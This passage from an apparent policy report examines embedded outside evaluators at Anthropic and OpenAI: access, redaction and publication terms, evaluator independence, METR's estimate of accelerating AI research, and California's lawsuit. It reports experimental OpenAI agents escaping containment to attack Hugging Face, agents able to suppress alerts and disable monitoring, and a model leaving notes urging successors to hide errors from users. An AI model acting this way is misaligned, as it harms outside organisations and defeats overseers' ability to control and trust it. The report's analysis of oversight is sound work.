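If METR can't see this material at all, the exception for legally privileged material may matter most. Companies often have lawyers direct the inquiry after a serious accident, partly so that the findings are privileged. If Anthropic did this after one of its models broke into another organization, METR might see the raw logs but not the company's own account of what went wrong. The architecture exception is easier to justify, since a rival could copy a design and METR can test a model's behavior without knowing its architecture. But without those details, METR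 would find it harder to judge whether a new design makes a model's reasoning more difficult to monitor.

METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Nobody is assigned to settle such disagreements. Still, a company that redacts something merely embarrassing risks a public complaint from the evaluator it invited. The Illinois law doesn't guarantee auditors the right to make such a complaint.

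### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic offers METR its best terms. The company is developing three tiers, and in October it was at an early stage with its other evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public | None named by Reuters |
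| 3 | Employee-like | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It had already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after this review.

It's sensible to try out an evaluator on a small task before trusting it with valuable secrets. But SecureBio writes its review knowing that Anthropic will read it before deciding whether to promote SecureBio from the first tier, and Anthropic can also block publication. A favorable first-tier review is therefore weaker evidence than the same review from METR. Anthropic has at least announced that SecureBio's review is under way, so people will notice if it never appears.

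Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face and was working on an arrangement with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty's work would include evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses and assessing whether they behave as intended.

### How METR got the right to publish

Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that publication would reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that the main difficulty was information that an evaluator needs to explain a risk but that a company regards as crucial intellectual property.

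On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed conditions for this kind of work. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any limits on access and any redactions. Anthropic's terms meet the condition about redactions fairly well. Publication also doesn't have to wait for the company's approval, although a long dispute over redactions could still delay a report. Encouraging staff to talk freely helps, but it isn't a promise that their managers won't find out what they said.

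Another of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had become more open in the negotiations shortly before the announcement. The press coverage may have helped, but METR already had a strong position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly committed the company in September to bringing in embedded evaluators, and few organizations are qualified to do the job. If METR had walked away and explained why, the commitment would have looked empty. A less well-known evaluator, or one that needed the money, would have found it harder to insist.

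### The question METR went in to answer

METR's report of November 5 grew out of an earlier disagreement with Anthropic. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports, which include a section on the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that safety measures can't keep up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed that section of the February report and found that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR also thought Anthropic's argument didn't account for the possibility that research would accelerate a lot before AI had fully automated it.

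In its next risk report, a 186-page document released in August, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low". It did so with noticeably less confidence because models had begun to reach the maximum score on its best tests, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is.

The rating matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In August it said it did not believe that it had reached this point, and it had invited METR to check, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor.)

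Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, wrote that this project began well before the embedded program and is separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. The two had different rules on publication, though they are easy to confuse because METR did both and they overlapped by two weeks.

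### Two years of progress in one

METR worked on the project from August 12 to October 29. Anthropic gave it data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This access is roughly what Brundage and colleagues expect at the second of their four audit levels.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

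Much of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

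METR could not have reached this figure using only released models. Anthropic had finished training three stronger ones between July and October, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Mythos, and had otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR attributes the difference between that estimate and its own to the newer models. The access therefore changed the figure, though not by much compared with the uncertainty.

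METR also gave several reasons to doubt its estimate. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may be the ones where AI is improving fastest. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look better by comparison. However, automating more of the research could speed up progress further. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the project, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

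### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speedup, but METR doubts that they could explain why it lasted. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup, though it calls this figure very uncertain.

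Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree. If half the time on a project goes to waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes the other half go 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. So even if the employees were right about their own work, their answers would be compatible with METR's estimate.

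Staff told METR that the research still advances mainly with AI as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold depends partly on whether AI must double the company's pace of progress by itself or only be the main reason the pace has doubled. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, with AI accounting for 80 percent of the extra unit. Without AI, it would make 1.2 units, so AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic would then have reached the threshold under the second reading but not the first.

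The stricter version may also be within reach. If AI's share stays at 80 percent, AI will have doubled the pace once the total pace is about 2.7 times the old one, which is within METR's range. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. The security measures it has promised are presumably expensive, which gives it a reason to prefer a stricter reading that makes the threshold harder to meet. But a company that wants to persuade others to slow down also has a reason to admit that AI is progressing quickly.

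METR published a second document on the same day, a review of the August risk report's section on automated research. METR had read the public report, a private version and other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This criticism bears more directly on Anthropic's honesty than the speed estimate does, because it means readers of the August report got a less worrying picture than the evidence supported. It doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. The pace was changing month by month, and two of the three unreleased models finished training after the period the report covered.

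### What Anthropic removed

For the November report, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR says the company used that right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the main evidence, showing what it could and couldn't discuss. It acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for a question this important.

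McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details of what is driving the speedup are "commercially sensitive" and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He said Anthropic was still assessing this tradeoff.

The safety argument is a good one. If METR is right that faster research is dangerous, it would make little sense to publish instructions for it. But Anthropic would want to keep the same details from its rivals even if publishing them were harmless, so an outsider can't tell how much safety concerns contributed to the decision to withhold them.

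The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. Readers can still see the benchmark trend and argue about whether it shows a doubling, but they can't assess the 80 percent figure in the same way, because Rodriguez reports that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible obstacles. These parts matter most for predicting whether the acceleration will continue. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR about how to interpret the evidence, and METR said that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Since experts who read the evidence disagreed about it, a summary of their conclusions is a poor substitute for the evidence itself.

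Anthropic could reduce this problem without revealing anything to rivals by showing the full report to a second qualified reader, such as the UK AI Security Institute. The institute could then say whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were reasonable. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials see unredacted IVO reports for much the same purpose.

The embedded program's narrower terms may also matter. Information about how a company divides its computing power between experiments is valuable to a competitor, but it isn't customer data or a privileged document, and it would count as model architecture only under a broad reading. If METR's embedded team writes about the speed of research, Anthropic will have to publish more than it did in November, interpret the categories broadly, or persuade METR to leave things out. METR could object publicly if Anthropic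 chose the broad interpretation.

McCandlish said on November 5 that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its scaling policy. The analysis would be most useful if it stated plainly how the company interprets its threshold, because outsiders could then apply the same test to METR's numbers.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR states in its *Featured Research* that it does not accept compensation for assessing risks. It relies on donations, so it doesn't lose a fee when it criticizes a developer. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and in 2024 it received support through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from philanthropists for large projects.

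Anthropic can influence METR without paying it, because it controls access to its unreleased models and internal data. METR can't get these elsewhere, and losing access would make it much less useful to its donors and less attractive to the researchers it wants to hire. AI companies also give METR ordinary model access and free tokens, the units in which they charge for use, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. But with $71 million, METR could presumably pay for a lot of ordinary model use itself.

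METR's record suggests that this hasn't made it timid. In May it told Anthropic that the February report's conclusion was poorly supported. Anthropic then let METR see much more, though the criticism may not have been the reason. If the company had instead reduced METR's access after a bad review, other evaluators would have learned that criticizing a developer could lose them access.

Donations can create the opposite bias. People who give money to study the dangers of AI may be more impressed by alarming results, and METR's staff know this. The November report isn't a very good example, though, because METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi.

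Anthropic's timing also deserves some suspicion. In early November it was preparing its first public share sale, which could become the largest ever. An independent report that the company's research had doubled in speed may worry people who fear AI but attract investors. McCandlish said the project began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress, so Anthropic probably didn't arrange it for the share sale. But its willingness to publish a finding that some investors will like doesn't show how it would treat one that everyone would dislike. The criticism of the August report is better evidence, since it's hard to see what Anthropic gained from it.

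Accenture, by contrast, is a commercial firm and presumably charges for Faculty's work. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic also announced a partnership to sell services based on Claude to large businesses, and Accenture said it would train about 30,000 employees to use the model. Accenture is big enough that a fee for testing models would hardly affect its revenue, but a report that damaged customers' confidence in Claude could hurt the larger partnership.

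Since 2002, American law has addressed a similar conflict in accounting by barring firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. AI has no general rule like this. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, and Accenture might have trouble meeting that condition.

Faculty's work can still be useful. If its staff discover that someone can trick Claude into revealing a customer's data, and they tell only Anthropic, the company has good reason to want an accurate answer and to fix the problem. The conflict matters if Anthropic later cites Faculty's favorable results as independent evidence that its models are safe.

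### Security at the evaluator

Developers' fear of leaks also applies to evaluators that take no money. On August 31, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and someone later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

At the time of the theft, METR had learned, or was about to learn, a great deal about Anthropic's unreleased models, which helps explain why the six evaluators use Anthropic's hardware. If they read Anthropic's documents on Anthropic's machines, a thief who gets into METR's network finds less to steal. The arrangement presumably also lets Anthropic see what METR reads. A company should keep records of who opens its most sensitive files, but an evaluator following up an employee's complaint would prefer that the company not know which files it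 looked at. METR has asked for private interviews, but those would not hide which files it reads.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. In daily practice, an embedded evaluator does resemble a bank examiner. Both learn how the institution works, see problems develop over months and talk to people below the top managers. An evaluator who visits for two weeks before a product launch can do little of this.

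Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he notes that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and procedures established over decades. He argues that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they would have to read an enormous number of documents while designing their own tests.

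A team of six may be less of a problem than Krell suggests. An INPO team puts about 80 person-weeks into studying a nuclear plant before it writes up its findings, and six people working full time provide nearly 300 in a year. But INPO's inspectors know what a well-run reactor looks like, and the plant they visit has changed little since the last inspection. METR has to work out what to look for while Anthropic trains new models every couple of months. Krell's suggestion to expand the team as the models become more capable is sensible. Rotating its members is sensible too, because people who share an office with the researchers they assess will come to like some of them.

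The larger difference is legal. American bank examiners have a right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't replace them with others it prefers. If they find something seriously wrong, their agency can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to stop. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, and it can't make the company delay a training run or even answer a question.

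One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that it can publish its findings. Bank regulators generally keep theirs confidential, and the bank isn't allowed to reveal them either, so depositors can learn of a problem too late even when examiners have found it. Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Legal powers did not help much because the supervisors were slow to use them, and customers could not react to warnings they had never seen.

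In some ways, the Peach Bottom nuclear plant is a closer precedent for METR's access than a bank is. The company brought in six engineers, who could not persuade its managers to act, and the plant shut down only after the engineers took their concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). METR can tell the public what it finds, but no American agency has the NRC's kind of authority over a frontier developer.

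State law provides a limited substitute. California can already penalize a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and Illinois will be able to do so from 2028. Suppose METR reports that Anthropic has crossed its threshold without taking the security measures it promised. If those measures are part of the framework Anthropic publishes under state law, an attorney general could use the report to open a case and demand the evidence Anthropic redacted. Anthropic could avoid this by taking the measures, but also by rewriting the threshold before METR finishes its report.

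## OpenAI's embedded assessments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental AI agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. About 700 of them got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the state complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

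By mid-November, OpenAI had agreed to let four outside organizations study its models from inside the company. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will do something close to an audit, because they will use non-public information to check OpenAI's claims about its models and safeguards. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's own researchers evaluate models. None of the four can certify a model or stop OpenAI from releasing one.

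### Six days on site

OpenAI first brought in outsiders to study the Hugging Face incident itself. It invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Mother Jones reported that they initially had two days at OpenAI, and that two more invitations brought the total to six days. The three therefore had at most 18 working days there between them.

They could study records of the agents' actions, but there was far more material than three people could read. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment and reliability were much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said that researchers lacked good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is trying to do.

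Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that the tools evaluators use for this work need evaluation themselves, which takes time. Suppose an AI tool reads 100,000 records and flags 200 as suspicious. A person can read the 200 and count the false alarms, but finding out what the tool missed is much slower. If it missed 100, a person would have to read about 1,000 of the unflagged records to expect to find one, and three people with six days on site don't have time to do much of that.

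### Altman's pledge and three dismissals

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to bring in embedded evaluators, after Anthropic had promised to do so. He said the evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Soon afterwards, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't judge by testing the model alone. Apollo asked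 for access equivalent to an employee's. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight when making decisions.

In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that.

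If the two former employees are right, OpenAI punished people for the kind of conversation that Altman's pledge should have made normal. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals don't reveal anything about its attitude to evaluators. Neither outsiders nor most of OpenAI's staff can easily tell which account is correct, so anyone thinking of telling an assessor about a problem now has to consider that the former employees may be right. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks to the authorities or to managers with the power to act, but it doesn't cover reports to a private assessor.

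### Four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the four agreements on November 16. According to the passages quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training). OpenAI gives each assessor what it thinks that assessor's question requires.

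| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models secretly work against OpenAI, and would its safeguards notice? | What misbehavior did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | What do models' internal workings show during training? |
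| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, some unreleased, with related code, data and monitoring records | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
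| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None | Unclear |
| OpenAI approves the assessor's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Contact with employees | Authorized employees, and Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
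| Publication | Two reports | Unclear | One report, without results on internal-only models | Some findings as the work progresses |

Among the teams whose size has been stated, Apollo Research's is the largest. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says six people will work within OpenAI for four months. That is about 100 person-weeks if they work full time, more than an INPO team spends studying a whole nuclear plant.

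The Apollo researchers will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining OpenAI's controls, that demanding tests don't provoke such behavior, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The first claim is an open question for OpenAI, which has already reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo will see training records that include the model's available reasoning and the rewards it earned, so it could check whether training encouraged similar behavior in the models it studies.

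Because Apollo checks specific claims like these, its work is closer to an audit than an open-ended search for problems would be. The work is also narrower, since Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News. If Apollo finds that no model tried to undermine OpenAI's controls in January, the finding won't cover a model that OpenAI's staff start using in February.

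METR has more freedom because it will set its own priorities, but it will investigate only one training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, which can teach it to cheat. OpenAI's announcement also says the two have preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

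According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's investigation would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. METR wrote in that proposal that an evaluator should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. METR already has people inside Anthropic, so it can at least compare OpenAI with a competitor, though OpenAI may see that as a reason to share less.

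Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI says its own researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's findings. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. Its work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a company that OpenAI might still want to buy is not an ideal judge of OpenAI's safety.

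### Transluce's terms

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail what the non-profit agreed to. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December. They will study OpenAI's tests for whether a model deceives or manipulates people, or cheats to get high scores. They can read models' unedited written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and they can run some of their own tests.

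Six weeks is about 30 working days, less any holidays, which is somewhat longer than the 20 that the European code normally requires before a release. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, so a refusal could embarrass the company. Such a publication term is useful for any assessor that cannot compel disclosure.

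Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and office space. Transluce therefore has no fee to lose if it criticizes OpenAI, but it could miss out on a second assessment. The two organizations intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. If OpenAI is unhappy with the first report, it can offer worse terms for the second.

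OpenAI must also approve each member of the Transluce team, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, given the risk of leaks, but OpenAI could also use confidentiality as a pretext for rejecting a well-informed critic. Transluce could make this harder by publishing how many people OpenAI rejected and on which grounds, without naming them.

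OpenAI's program also has rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods, much as Brundage and colleagues had recommended.

### What Transluce can publish

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information". Almost everything Transluce learns at OpenAI will be non-public, so the second category could cover most of its evidence. Anthropic's agreement with METR limits redactions to narrower categories. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

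Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most damaging restriction, because experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose OpenAI's tests catch deception in its released models but miss it in a stronger internal one. Transluce could discover this and still have to publish a report with results only from the released models. Transluce might say in the report that the restrictions had affected its conclusions, but readers wouldn't know whether it had found something alarming or had only been unable to finish a comparison.

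The full findings, including anything the public can't read, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on a bad finding because it kept the power to halt the release of a model when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or directly to the committee.

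Transluce also writes its own public report, which is better than the company-written summary that Brundage and colleagues proposed. But the committee is a poor substitute for the arbitrator they proposed for disputes over redactions, because the committee belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI.

Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluators. If other assessors do the same, readers can compare how much freedom each one had. AEF-1 covers the conditions evaluators work under, so meeting it doesn't mean that a model is safe.

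### What employees can tell Apollo

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor stopped recording agents' actions for a weekend. Apollo can't simply report this, but it can ask OpenAI to confirm it, or look for the gap in the monitoring records and report what it finds. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

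The rule has a sensible purpose, since people misremember things and a casual remark isn't enough to support a finding. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing. If managers refuse, the auditor may have to decline to give an opinion on the accounts, which investors take very seriously. But nobody yet knows how seriously OpenAI's customers or regulators would take a refusal to attest.

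The rule also works much better for facts that leave a record, such as a gap in monitoring. If the engineer instead says that a manager told the team to ignore warnings before a deadline, Apollo may not be able to see any record of it. OpenAI would then have to vouch for evidence of its own misconduct before Apollo could publish it. Asking for the attestation would also reveal that somebody had talked, and if only three authorized employees knew about the instruction, OpenAI might be able to guess who.

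OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before they have a substantive conversation. The people who know about a problem may not be among those chosen. Suppose 400 people work on a model, 5 of them know that a monitor has a serious gap, and OpenAI authorizes 40 people to speak to Apollo. If it picked the 40 at random, there would be about a 59 percent chance that none of the 5 was among them. OpenAI won't pick at random. It could make Apollo more likely to reach one of the 5 by choosing the people who know most about monitoring, or less likely by choosing the most loyal.

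An assessor could avoid part of this problem if employees could contact it privately. OpenAI would lose only the ability to know who was talking to the assessor. It could still forbid the assessor to publish trade secrets, and the attestation rule could still apply to anything the assessor wanted to publish.

### Whether this is employee-like access

Critics say the agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. Mowshowitz was happier with the program and called the four assessors good choices, but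 he also concluded that it doesn't meet the pledge. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

The critics are right on the narrow point that the assessors lack employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo, which in September had asked for access equivalent to an employee's, calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights.

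OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It said it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and share what it learns, so that the industry can develop good practices. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for checking its safety claims.

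OpenAI is partly right about standards. Chen and colleagues also think it is still unclear what makes an evaluation good. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for outside evaluators but doesn't settle how much of a company an embedded team should see. Still, Altman had offered a fairly clear measure when he compared the assessors to employees. Even without an industry standard, OpenAI knew that its own researchers use Slack and can talk to colleagues without permission. METR and Apollo had both published proposals by then, and Anthropic had announced its arrangement with METR a month earlier.

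The promise of deeper access is more persuasive, because the terms have already improved in one respect. In a pilot review last summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers how redactions affect their conclusions. Starting with a small project also makes sense. But OpenAI has not said when it will provide the access Altman described, so it can call the program a first phase indefinitely.

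OpenAI's announcement linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. It did not mention Altman's pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating from it. The Accord would be easier to satisfy, since it doesn't commit the company to giving assessors the same access as an employee.

The agreement planned with Transluce for early 2027 will be a better test of OpenAI's intentions. The company's defense of its pilot will look fair if Transluce can then interview employees privately and publish results about internal-only models. If the new agreement only adds time and documents, the critics' interpretation will be hard to reject.

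### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He had already served the company with an investigative subpoena. This happened in September according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and in October according to IBTimes UK.

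The suit claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organizations' systems. It also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance. Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI reported losing control of agents during testing in each of them, but not all were attacks on outsiders.

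OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Anthropic's models also got into other organizations' systems, which supports his point, but a rival's similar failure wouldn't make OpenAI's safeguards adequate. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

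Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both of the named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each customer who saw a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion for each entity. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. An order to change its practices could force the company to accept conditions that no assessor has been able to negotiate.

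The lawsuit gives OpenAI reasons both to welcome assessors and to restrict them. Replying to the suit, Pusateri cited the independent reports on the Hugging Face incident as part of OpenAI's effort to understand what went wrong, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI could use a favorable report from Apollo or Transluce in the same way.

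But Bonta also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. His complaint mentions OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. He could use an unfavorable assessment in the same way. Transluce's unredacted report might not stay private, since California could try to obtain it from OpenAI through the court.

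California's lawyers can demand answers in a way the assessors can't, although the state's experience suggests this takes time. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about the incidents, so the full extent of the problem was still unknown. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

The lawsuit probably didn't cause the agreements, because Transluce published its terms on November 13, three days before Bonta filed. The investigation that preceded the suit may have helped, along with the Accord, Anthropic's example and public anger about the incidents. ITPro thinks political pressure forced OpenAI to agree, while Mowshowitz credits the company for agreeing when nobody was forcing it to. Both views are defensible, because no law required OpenAI to accept assessors, but refusing them after Altman's pledge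 would have been embarrassing.

### When the findings are due

If Transluce starts on time, its fieldwork will end in mid-January 2027. Apollo hasn't said when its four months begin, but even if it started on the day of the announcement, it wouldn't finish until mid-March. Redactions could delay both reports further.

In October, METR and Redwood disclosed that their summer pilot review had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the safeguards it was using, though METR and Redwood hadn't verified this. OpenAI has since released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign. OpenAI chose the data itself, so the release is evidence of greater openness but not of what an outsider would find.

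## Promises to pause when competitors do not

A developer can set a deployment standard for itself by promising not to train or release a model until certain safeguards are ready. Anthropic and OpenAI both made such promises in their safety frameworks, with exceptions in case a competitor was less careful. The developer writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether it has passed, so these promises aren't evaluation, audit or certification. Both companies held models back in 2026, though mostly after something had gone wrong.

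### Anthropic's promise before February 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the change, listed dangerous capabilities, such as significantly helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each one required. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model lacked one of these capabilities, it would act as though the model had it.

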